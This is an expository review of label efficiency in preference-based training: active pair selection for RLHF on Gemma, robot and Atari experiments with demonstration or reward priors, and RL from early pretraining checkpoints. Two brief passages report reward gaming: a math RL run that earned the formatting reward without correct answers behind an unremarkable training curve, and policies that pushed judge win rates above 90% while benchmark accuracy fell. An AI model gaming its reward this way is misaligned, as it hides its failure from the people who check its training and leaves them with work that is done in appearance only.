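The value of pretraining can't be calculated by dividing one of these label counts by another. That would require the number of labels the same language task takes from random weights, which none of these projects measured. Their methods would not work from that starting point. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens at each step, and a continuation in the style tasks was 24 tokens long. Suppose 50 of those tokens would be acceptable at every step. An untrained model choosing at random would then produce a readable continuation about once in $10^{72}$ attempts, so labelers would almost certainly see only gibberish, whether they made 5,000 choices or 1.4 million.

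## Experiments on choosing comparisons for language models

A rule for choosing robot clips can select only from behaviors the robot has already produced, and most of those are failures early in training. By contrast, a pretrained language model can write 16 readable answers to one request before anyone has labeled anything. Asghari and colleagues measured how much a selection rule can reduce the number of labels needed when training starts from such a model.

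### One judge and four training methods

Their starting policy was the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning but before any preference training. They took 202,000 different prompts on writing, coding, math, science and other subjects from an internal collection. They trained on 200,000 of these and used the rest to tune settings and run the final evaluation.

The simulated judge, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, draws its choices at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Its choices on close pairs can therefore be inconsistent, unlike those of the error-free teachers in many control experiments. The same judge also compares the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The win rate is the average probability that it prefers the trained model's answer, so 50% means no improvement.

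The experiment compared four methods:

- Offline RLHF collects every choice on the starting model's answers, then fits a reward model, then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF pauses after every 25,600 choices and retrains both models from their starting points on all the choices so far. The new policy writes the next answers.
- Online RLHF adjusts both models after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and the judge compares two of them picked at random.
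- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, but uses an estimate of uncertainty to pick the two answers.

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change they call an affirmative nudge. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of beating another. Training would normally push the first answer up and the second down, each with a strength of 0.2. The nudge adds a small constant, so a nudge of 0.05 would change these to 0.25 up and 0.15 down. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

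### Picking two answers out of sixteen

Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. To choose among them, the method attaches 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model. Each head adds the outputs of two networks to the main reward estimate. The first network is random and never changes, and the second is trained on the labels. The second network learns to offset the random one for answers similar to those already judged, but the random part remains for unfamiliar answers, so the heads disagree about them.

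Each head $Z$ predicts the probability that the judge prefers answer $Y$ to answer $Y'$ for prompt $X$. The method asks about the pair for which these predictions vary most:

$$\arg\max_{Y,Y'}\ \operatorname{Var}_Z\big[p(Y\succeq Y'\mid X,Z)\big].$$

Suppose the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The example below uses four answers and three heads, with invented rewards.

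| Answer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Positive." | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B. "Positive sentiment." | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C. "Neutral." | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| D. A salad recipe | −2.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.52, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.0004 |
| A and C | 0.88, 0.27, 0.50 | 0.064 |
| A and D | 0.98, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.0002 |

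The method selects the pair A and C for labeling, which has the highest variance of the six pairs. The heads all predict that A and B are about equal and that A beats D, so labeling either of those pairs would add little information.

The prompt and the first three answers come from the paper. There, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." were the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral." were the most informative. The prompt in a second example is a question about why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933. The least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences. The answers in the most informative pair reached the same conclusion but supported it differently.

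Asghari and colleagues chose these examples to be simple and extreme, but they are still informative because the heads had not yet been trained on any labels. In the control experiments, disagreement between untrained reward models reflected nothing about the task. Here the heads sit on top of a pretrained language model, which probably represents two phrasings of one answer as more similar than two different answers. Random heads would then disagree more about differences in meaning than in wording. If so, the prior helps to choose the first questions as well as to write the answers.

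### A tenfold saving and its sources

Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF's 200,000-label result with fewer than 20,000 labels. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier active methods were reported to need two to five times fewer labels, on a narrower range of prompts.

Some of the tenfold saving comes from online updating and some from the choice of queries. The published curves show that plain online training, which doesn't select queries, also did much better than offline training. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, the curves show that periodic and plain online training help but don't match online training with query selection. The paper gives no label ratio for plain online training, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the saving comes from each source.

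The gap between the two online curves mostly reflects the effect of query selection, because both methods train the policy on a single reward estimate and update that estimate in the same way. The 100 heads are used only to choose queries. The information-directed version uses a larger network for its main reward estimate, but giving the other methods such a network didn't help them.

The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret, because the online version also has the nudge and trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers as well as on the labeled pair. Periodic training can't separate these effects at small budgets. It makes its first update after 25,600 labels, so with 20,000 it is still the same as offline training.

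### The thousandfold projection

The paper also projects that a million labels chosen this way would match a billion offline labels. This figure is an extrapolation. For each method, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve for the win rate after $n$ choices,

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

The win rate is 50% when $n=a$, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If the exponents are $b_{\text{info}}$ and $b_{\text{off}}$, setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to

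$$n^{\,b_{\text{info}}/b_{\text{off}}-1}.$$

The saving can rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million only if $b_{\text{info}}$ is about 2.2 times $b_{\text{off}}$. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested and assumes both win rates keep approaching 100%. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, the win rates of all methods appeared to level off.

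### The forerunner

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two for a simulated judge to compare. To measure progress, they had the reward model pick the best of 100 answers to each new prompt. The judge was noisy, giving the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time on average, less often than InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other.

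The experiments compared random pairs with three active rules. Boltzmann exploration favored answers with high predicted reward and ignored uncertainty. Infomax picked the pair on which ten reward heads disagreed most. Double Thompson sampling drew two heads at random and compared the answer that each scored highest. It performed best, matching the performance of random pairs at 30,000 labels with only about 3,000.

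Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this is because it selects for information about rewards whether or not that information helps to find the best answer. Suppose the earlier example had a fifth answer, E, a list of vegetable prices, and the three heads gave it rewards of −4.0, −0.5 and −3.0. The variance across heads would then be higher for D and E, at 0.097, than for A and C, so infomax would choose to compare two useless answers. No head ranks D or E first, so double Thompson sampling could choose that pair only if it had run out of attempts to find two different top-ranked answers.

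Information-directed exploration succeeded in 2026, although its rule is almost the same as infomax's. One likely reason is that the language model now learns too. In 2024 the model was fixed, so it kept producing the same share of poor answers throughout training. A model that improves produces fewer of them, so the most uncertain pair is more likely to consist of two answers worth comparing. Neither paper tested this explanation. Between the two, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) combined Thompson sampling with a language model that learned during data collection.

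### Uncertain pairs and pairs with a wide gap

The best pair to label also depends on how training uses it. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open-weight models answer each prompt, applied different rules for choosing two of the answers, and used a large language model as the judge. They used each resulting dataset to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

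| Rule for choosing the pair | DPO, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain (infomax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| One head's best answer against another's worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Large model against small model, no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

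Both rules that favored wide gaps beat random pairs by a large margin. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Much of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of answer preferences, but DRTS's average gain on the other three benchmarks was also more than twice that of random pairs. Infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs with DPO. The latter often compared two strong answers, so its pairs offered little contrast to learn from.

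This is compatible with the earlier calculations, in which a label that everyone can predict provides almost no information, because those calculations measure how much we learn about the judge from a label. DPO trains directly on the text of both answers, so the model can learn to write more like the better one even if the judge's choice was obvious. In this experiment, the better answer could also come from a much larger model. Pairing a large model with a small one gave the best DPO result without any judgments but by far the worst reward model, which supports this explanation.

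Asghari and colleagues' method asks the judge about uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then also trains the policy on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. This may be why asking about uncertain pairs worked in their method but failed with DPO. The ranking of the rules for choosing pairs also depends on the training algorithm. Random pairs did well with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, but only when the datasets were large.

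The wide-gap rules save labels rather than computation, because 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

### Choosing which prompts to label

A project can also save labels by skipping prompts whose answers are all alike. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) score each prompt by sampling several answers, using an existing reward model to predict the winner of every pair, and computing the variance of those predictions. They contrast "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets nearly the same answer every time, with "How to hack a computer?", which can get anything from a refusal to instructions.

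They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. The variance is about 0.0006 for a prompt whose pairs are all predicted at 52.5% to 47.5%, and 0.16 for one whose pairs are all predicted at 90% to 10%. Other things being equal, the upper limit on the update is about six times as high for the second prompt. The limit rules out a large update when the variance is low enough, but a prompt with high variance may still produce a small or unhelpful one.

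In one experiment, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on all of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Guo and colleagues describe its labels as human, whereas Melikidze and colleagues describe the dataset as synthetic, with a judge model scoring the answers. Selecting the prompts also requires an already trained reward model, and the 10% figure doesn't count the labels used to train it. Asghari and colleagues took their prompts in random order and left prompt selection to future work.

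Zhao and Jun favor pairs whose order is still in doubt, and point out that the pair with the widest uncertainty isn't always the most useful to ask about. Suppose the reward difference is between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.5 and 0.7 for another. The first range is wider, but the first pair's winner is already clear, so they would ask about the second. Their methods improved on standard designs in tests with real preference data. Asghari and colleagues measure uncertainty in win probabilities instead, which has a similar effect. The first range becomes 73% to 99% and the second 38% to 67%, so the second is now slightly wider.

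### When random pairs did just as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. For active selection, they first chose the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward, which is how much more the trained model favors an answer than the starting model did.

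Win rates were similar to or lower than those with random pairs, including when versions of GPT-5 acted as judges. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The extra time matters most when a program supplies the labels, and would matter less if a person spent a minute or more on each one.

The active rule did prevent some failures. With one judge, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs, because some runs collapsed. Active selection hardly changed the score. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

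Oh and colleagues suggest that strong pretrained models already produce candidates useful enough for random pairs to suffice. They did not test this by weakening the prior, and their rule differs from Asghari and colleagues' in ways that could also explain the result. Oh and colleagues' rule has no separate reward model and no set of heads whose disagreement indicates uncertainty about the judge's preferences. Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a reward model and found it much less effective than their online method.

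The same experiments show a weakness of win rates. When a small, weak reward model gave the labels, win rates often exceeded 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Asghari and colleagues used a much stronger Gemini-based judge, but they too measured progress with the judge that supplied the labels. Their tenfold saving is therefore in learning to satisfy that judge, and they did not repeat the experiment with people.

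### Why selection may pay more here than in control

Choosing two of 16 sampled answers can make a rare kind of answer at most eight times as common in the queries as in the samples. The limit for the 2017 robot method is ten times. The language-model method therefore has no advantage in the number of candidates, but it may have a large advantage in what the candidates contain.

Suppose some fraction of a policy's answers are good, and the judge learns most from comparing a good answer with an ordinary one. The table shows how often a random pair contains one of each, and how often a perfect selection rule could find such a pair among 16 answers.

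| Share of good answers | Random pair | Best pair among 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 9.5% | 56% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.0016% |

Selection helps most when the starting policy is between poor and very good, so that good answers are uncommon but likely to appear among 16. If the policy is poor, selection multiplies a tiny chance by eight and the chance is still tiny, as in the combination lock. If the policy is very good, random pairs already work and selection can at most double the rate, which fits Oh and colleagues' explanation.

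Asghari and colleagues' method relies heavily on the prior to generate candidate answers. When writing answers for the judge, the policy picks each token from its five most probable. After pretraining, those five usually continue the text sensibly, so each of the 16 answers is plausible. In a model with random weights, the five tokens would be arbitrary.

The claim that the prior makes selection more valuable is still an inference. No study has held the selection method fixed while removing the prior, and language models differ from robots in other ways that could matter. For example, a language model can answer the same prompt 16 times, while two robot clips usually start from different positions.

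## Experiments that make the prior stronger or weaker

The value of a prior is easiest to see when researchers change only the prior during training. Several groups have come close to this. In games and robot control, they gave some agents demonstrations, data from related tasks or records of failed attempts, and compared them with agents trained without such data. With language models, they started reinforcement learning from checkpoints saved early in pretraining, when the models could still do very little.

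### Atari agents that begin by imitating an expert

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues added a prior to the 2017 method. A game tester played three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, and the agent first learned to imitate this play. The first clips the judge compared therefore came from an imitator instead of a random network. While the agent then trained on preferences, the tester's play stayed in the replay buffer, and a penalty kept pushing the agent toward the tester's actions in the situations the tester had faced.

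The experiments compared agents trained with and without demonstrations on budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, with three runs per condition. A simulated teacher gave most of the labels. The playing times in the table are calculated from the number of recorded steps, at 15 steps per second.

| Game | Expert's playing time | Expert's average score | Effect of adding demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
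| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 min | 33,220 | Progress where there had been none |
| Private Eye | 12 min | 72,415 | Progress where there had been none |
| Hero | 37 min | 71,023 | Large gain |
| Q\*bert | 84 min | 89,210 | Better with 1,133 labels than with 6,800 and no demonstrations |
| Enduro | 47 min | 641 | Lower scores |
| Beamrider, Breakout, Pong | 12 to 43 min | 16,204; 38; −8 | No significant difference |
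| Seaquest | 64 min | 74,374 | Possibly lower scores |

The clearest sign that labels are wasted without demonstrations comes from Hero, where more labels improved agents only when they also had demonstrations. In Q\*bert, demonstrations save a lot of human time, even counting the expert's. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, 1,133 labels and 84 minutes of play take just under three hours, compared with about nine hours for 6,800 labels alone. Over all the games, they estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given score. A single recorded episode was often enough for a significant improvement.

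When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the imitation penalty during training, scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The demonstrations were therefore still guiding the agent long after the first labels, so they did more than improve the early clips.

The same guidance did harm where the expert played badly. In Enduro, agents without demonstrations scored about 1,600 with the full label budget, far above the expert's 641, and imitating the expert held agents back. In some runs, a program also added up to 1,000 automatic labels by pairing clips of the imitator with clips of the expert and always marking the expert's clip as better. These labels helped in the three games chosen for being hard to explore, but they hurt in Breakout, where the expert never sent the ball through a tunnel to the back of the wall. In Private Eye, training on preferences made the agent much worse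 than imitation alone unless it also had the automatic labels.

In some of the runs with demonstrations, contractors labeled the clips instead of a program. In Montezuma's Revenge, training failed with their labels but succeeded with the program's. The contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a useful direction, but Ibarz and colleagues found that such labels led agents to repeat the same behavior rather than progress. In these games, expert demonstrations guided exploration more reliably than labels that rewarded apparent exploration.

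### A prior over rewards

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, gave their agent a prior over rewards rather than the prior over behavior that demonstrations provide. They pretrained its reward model on ten other robot-arm tasks and trained its policy from scratch.

The method looks for starting weights $\psi$ that a few labels can turn into a good reward model for a new task. It uses a meta-learning algorithm called MAML, which minimizes

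$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi,\mathcal{D}_i),\,\mathcal{D}_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of labeled pairs for earlier task $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual preference loss and $\alpha$ is a step size. For each earlier task, the algorithm takes a trial step from $\psi$ and measures the resulting loss. It then adjusts $\psi$ to lower the losses measured after these trial steps. On a new task, it resets the reward model to $\psi$ after every feedback session and refits it to all the labels collected so far. Agents did worse when Hejna and Sadigh used the pretrained weights only once, at the start.

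With a simulated teacher, the method used a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budget for each task, or 200 labels for closing a window and 2,500 for Sweep Into. On five of six Meta-World tasks, it matched SAC trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from that few labels and caught up only when given 20 times as many.

Neither agent started with a competent policy, so random early behavior can't by itself explain why PEBBLE needed so many labels. Its reward model must have used many of them to learn things it could have learned from other tasks, such as the value of moving the gripper toward an object. The effects of the reward prior and the behavioral prior soon mix, however, because a pretrained reward model steers the agent toward objects and the judge then sees more useful clips. Near the end of training on Window Close, one of the method's queries compared a closed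 window with an open one, while a PEBBLE query from the same stage showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

Hejna and Sadigh also tried practice without labels, but it helped little on these tasks, so they left it out for every method, including PEBBLE. They suggest that brief exploration covers enough of what a running robot can do, but too little for an arm that must reach an object before manipulating it.

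One person familiar with preference-based learning then trained agents on four tasks, using 36 to 100 labels per task in sessions of 22 minutes to about an hour. Like the contractors of 2017, this person judged agents that had not practiced first. On the two Meta-World tasks, the person skipped fewer pairs and agreed with the true reward more often on the new method's queries than on PEBBLE's. This is some evidence that better-directed behavior is easier to judge, but it comes from one judge and two runs per method.

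Building the prior took 1.5 million labels, with 6,000 labeled pairs for each of 250 variations of the ten earlier tasks. That is slightly more than Meta collected for *Llama 2*. A program generated the labels from known rewards, mostly on clips from scripted controllers that could already do some task. If people had supplied the labels, it would take about 32 tasks like Sweep Into, where the prior saves 47,500 labels, to save as many as it took to build. It would take about 395 tasks like closing a window, where the prior saves 3,800.

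The new tasks also have to resemble the old ones. In a test with a simulated cheetah, the reward model first learned to reward ten running speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 meters per second, then had to adapt to 1.5. The method needed about 100 labels, while PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000. But 1.5 is exactly the average of the ten training speeds, so it is about the easiest new target. On Door Close, the prior hindered learning because the pretrained reward model favored grasping the handle first, while PEBBLE made some progress by slamming the arm into the door.

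Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, transferred policies rather than reward models between tasks. Their agent learns a policy on related tasks, then uses comparisons to infer what a new task requires and adapts the policy to it. The learned policy is a prior over behavior, but it doesn't require a person to demonstrate the new task.

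### A prior from the agent's own failures

A game tester and a scripted controller both know how to do something well. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a prior from behavior that achieves almost nothing:

1. A random policy acts for 50,000 steps.
2. A program gives every step the lowest reward possible in the task.
3. The reward model trains on these steps, and the agent stores them in its replay buffer.
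4. The agent acts and learns for a short time before the first query. The judge sees clips of this newer behavior and none from the original 50,000 steps.

Giving every random step the minimum reward is slightly wrong, because some of these steps earn more. But it gives the reward model information that behavior elsewhere could earn more, which comparisons of random clips can't provide because they reveal only differences in reward.

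Muslimani and Taylor added this step to PEBBLE, SURF and two other methods on nine simulated tasks. Learning improved significantly in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never became significantly worse. The unmodified methods had the same label budgets and access to the same random data. The experiment therefore shows that the step can improve results with a fixed number of labels, but it doesn't measure how many labels the step saves.

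They also tested the method with 16 people. Too few studies do this. Fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies they surveyed had used judges other than the authors. Seven participants used 40 labels each to teach a pendulum to swing up and balance, and twelve used 48 each to teach a cart to swing up and balance a pole. In both tasks, the method did significantly better than PEBBLE on final performance or on learning speed. The instructions were to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, even if both attempts were bad. People can therefore give useful answers about poor behavior when they know what progress looks like.

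| Study | What the prior covers | Source of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Behavior, and rewards when a program adds labels | An expert playing the same game |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Rewards | Related tasks with known rewards |
| Ren and colleagues | Behavior | Related tasks |
| Muslimani and Taylor | Rewards, and indirectly behavior | The agent's own random actions |

Language-model projects usually have both kinds of prior, because the policy and the reward model both start from pretrained networks. The reward model can therefore represent what two answers mean before it sees any preferences. Comparing RLHF on a language model with preference-based training of an untrained robot changes both priors at once.

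### Tuning pretrained robot policies

Recent robot policies offer a closer parallel to RLHF. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) started from diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations to turn random noise into a sequence of movements. One person labeled 1,024 pairs of states for each new preference. In simulation, a policy that stacked blocks learned to place them more precisely, and the average final distance between their centers fell from 3.9 to 0.9 centimeters. The success rate rose from 88% to 92%.

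A policy that pushed a T-shaped block to a target learned to keep out of a forbidden area. Its success rate fell from 98% to 90%, and its runs became twice as long because it had to take a detour. The policy had learned to push the block to the target entirely from demonstrations, so the labels didn't have to teach that skill. But it lost much of the skill when the researchers set the penalty for moving away from the original policy too low. The researchers still used 1,024 labels, more than the 700 that taught a robot to run in 2017, even though the labels only had to describe a region or a distance. They didn't report trying fewer.

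*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later project led by Chen, used only 100 human comparisons. A humanoid robot learned to pack a box, insert a bottle into a carrier and pass a plate between its hands. The researchers started with Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and trained it on two hours of demonstrations per task. They then gave recorded runs to a second pretrained model, which generated several ways to score each step. They kept the scores that best matched the human comparisons and trained a reward model on them. A hundred two-way choices provide at most 100 bits of information, so most of the detail in this reward model must have come from the pretrained model that generated the scores.

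After two rounds of 100 practice runs per task, the robot succeeded almost every time. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues then repeated the procedure with another pretrained robot model, π0.5, using the same demonstrations, reward model and number of practice runs. π0.5 improved but leveled off at a much lower success rate. The stronger starting model therefore achieved more with the same human labels, but the two models also differ in architecture and size. The researchers didn't vary the number of labels, so the experiment can't show whether more labels would have helped π0.5 or how many more it would have needed.

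Other projects don't ask people for side-by-side comparisons. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) starts from π0.5, tuned on 50 demonstrations per task, and learns from moments when a person takes over the controls. It treats each ten-step stretch of the person's actions as better than what the robot would have done from the same position. A 50-step intervention gives 41 overlapping pairs, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of human work. *NORA-1.5* (2025) generates preferences from a learned model of the environment and from the distance to an expert's actions, and *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) derives them from progress measured against demonstrations. These methods need few or no human comparisons because they use other human data instead, so their low comparison counts don't measure how much a prior improves each label.

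### Language models taken out of pretraining early

Pretraining allows a finer comparison, because one model passes through many levels of ability while its architecture stays the same. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They then ran reinforcement learning directly on the checkpoints with math problems. A program rewarded correct answers and gave a small reward for the right format.

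The checkpoint at 4 billion tokens was only 8% of the way through pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2% to about 18%. For checkpoints at 10 billion tokens or later, reinforcement learning alone matched the standard sequence of imitating written solutions and then applying reinforcement learning.

A success rate of only 2% was enough because the algorithm sampled a group of 32 answers to each question. It reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so the model can't learn about correctness from a group with no correct answers. If every question were equally hard, 48% of groups would contain at least one correct answer at a 2% success rate, compared with only 3% at a 0.1% success rate.

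Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, success also depended on the random seed. Some runs failed to improve, and the 18% comes from one that succeeded. In one failed run, the model earned the reward for correct formatting on new problems but not for correct answers. Its training reward looked almost the same as a successful run's, so the researchers could not have spotted the failure from the training curve alone.

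A better predictor was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Pass@k is a practical proxy for what the coverage coefficient describes, because measuring it requires only sampled answers and a way to check them. Part of the relationship is unsurprising, since a model that starts higher can finish higher without gaining more.

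The content of pretraining mattered as well as the amount. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, direct reinforcement learning fell short of the standard sequence. To close the gap, Bansal and colleagues tried a model with 4 billion parameters, which started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the small model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining produced much larger gains. The original mixture was already about 20% math, so a model trained on ordinary web text would probably need more than 4 billion tokens to reach the same point.

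### Where practice adds most

Bansal and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining on a fixed mixture of real text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled their models' training data exactly. They generated arithmetic word problems with a set number of operations and pretrained 100-million-parameter models on problems with two to ten operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems from different difficulty ranges and measured pass@128, counting an answer as correct only if its steps were also correct.

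On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning made the first answer more reliable but didn't raise pass@128, because the models could already solve these problems within 128 attempts. The largest gains, up to 42% in pass@128, came from training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model sometimes solved. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved, worked less well. The calculation for choosing two answers out of 16 showed the same pattern, with selection helping most when good answers were uncommon but not extremely rare.

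Another experiment changed the prior and kept the reinforcement learning the same. The models learned to solve long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but any problems they saw in a second setting, such as teachers in a school, had only two operations. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1%, the models learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations there. The prior needed to contain only enough parts of a solution for reinforcement learning to combine them.

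Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between further pretraining and reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on problems of 11 to 14 operations, followed by reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Performance on those problems still benefited from using most of the computation for reinforcement learning, so the extra pretraining did not replace the need for exploration.

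### The missing experiment

These language-model experiments test exploration by showing when a model can find an answer worth rewarding. Programs checked every answer, so nobody had to ration feedback, and the experiments therefore don't test label efficiency. In Bansal and colleagues' setup, each batch had 512 questions with 32 answers each, or 16,384 answers. A person spending one minute on each answer would need 273 hours to check one batch.

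Human comparisons might also work earlier in pretraining than automatic checks do. A program that checks only the result gives two wrong answers the same score, while a person could prefer the one with a correct first step. But answers from weak checkpoints might be so garbled that people can't choose between them, which is similar to the complaint about flailing robots.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to run one preference method with the same judges from checkpoints of graded strength. The happy continuations that Ziegler and colleagues collected would suit this well, since about 5,000 choices were enough with a fully pretrained model and anyone can judge the result. A workable design would have these features:

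- The policy starts from one of four checkpoints, from barely readable to fully pretrained.
- The reward model starts either from the same checkpoint as the policy or from the fully pretrained model. This separates the prior over behavior from the prior over rewards.
- Every run has the same prompts, the same number of sampled texts and the same rule for choosing queries.
- Judges don't know which checkpoint wrote a text, and may answer "can't decide".
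- Other judges compare the results with one fixed set of reference texts. If each model competed with its own starting point, the weakest checkpoint would have the easiest opponent.

With three seeds for each combination and up to 5,000 choices per run, this would take about 120,000 choices. At the earlier estimate of 27 seconds per choice among four, judging would take about 900 hours, less than half the labeling time for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. Researchers could run the whole design with a simulated judge first, then repeat the most informative parts with people.

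The main result would be the number of labels each run needs to reach the same quality. If a weak checkpoint needed 4,000 labels and the finished model needed 500, the prior would have reduced the number of labels needed on that task by seven eighths. If the weak checkpoint never reached that quality, researchers could let it sample more texts per prompt without adding labels. If it then caught up, that would show that computation can replace part of the prior, as the theorems suggest.

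Robotics researchers could run the same test by training one policy design on 0, 10, 50 and 200 demonstrations, then giving each version the same preference training. Reporting the hours spent on demonstrations and on labels would also show where an extra hour of human work helps most.
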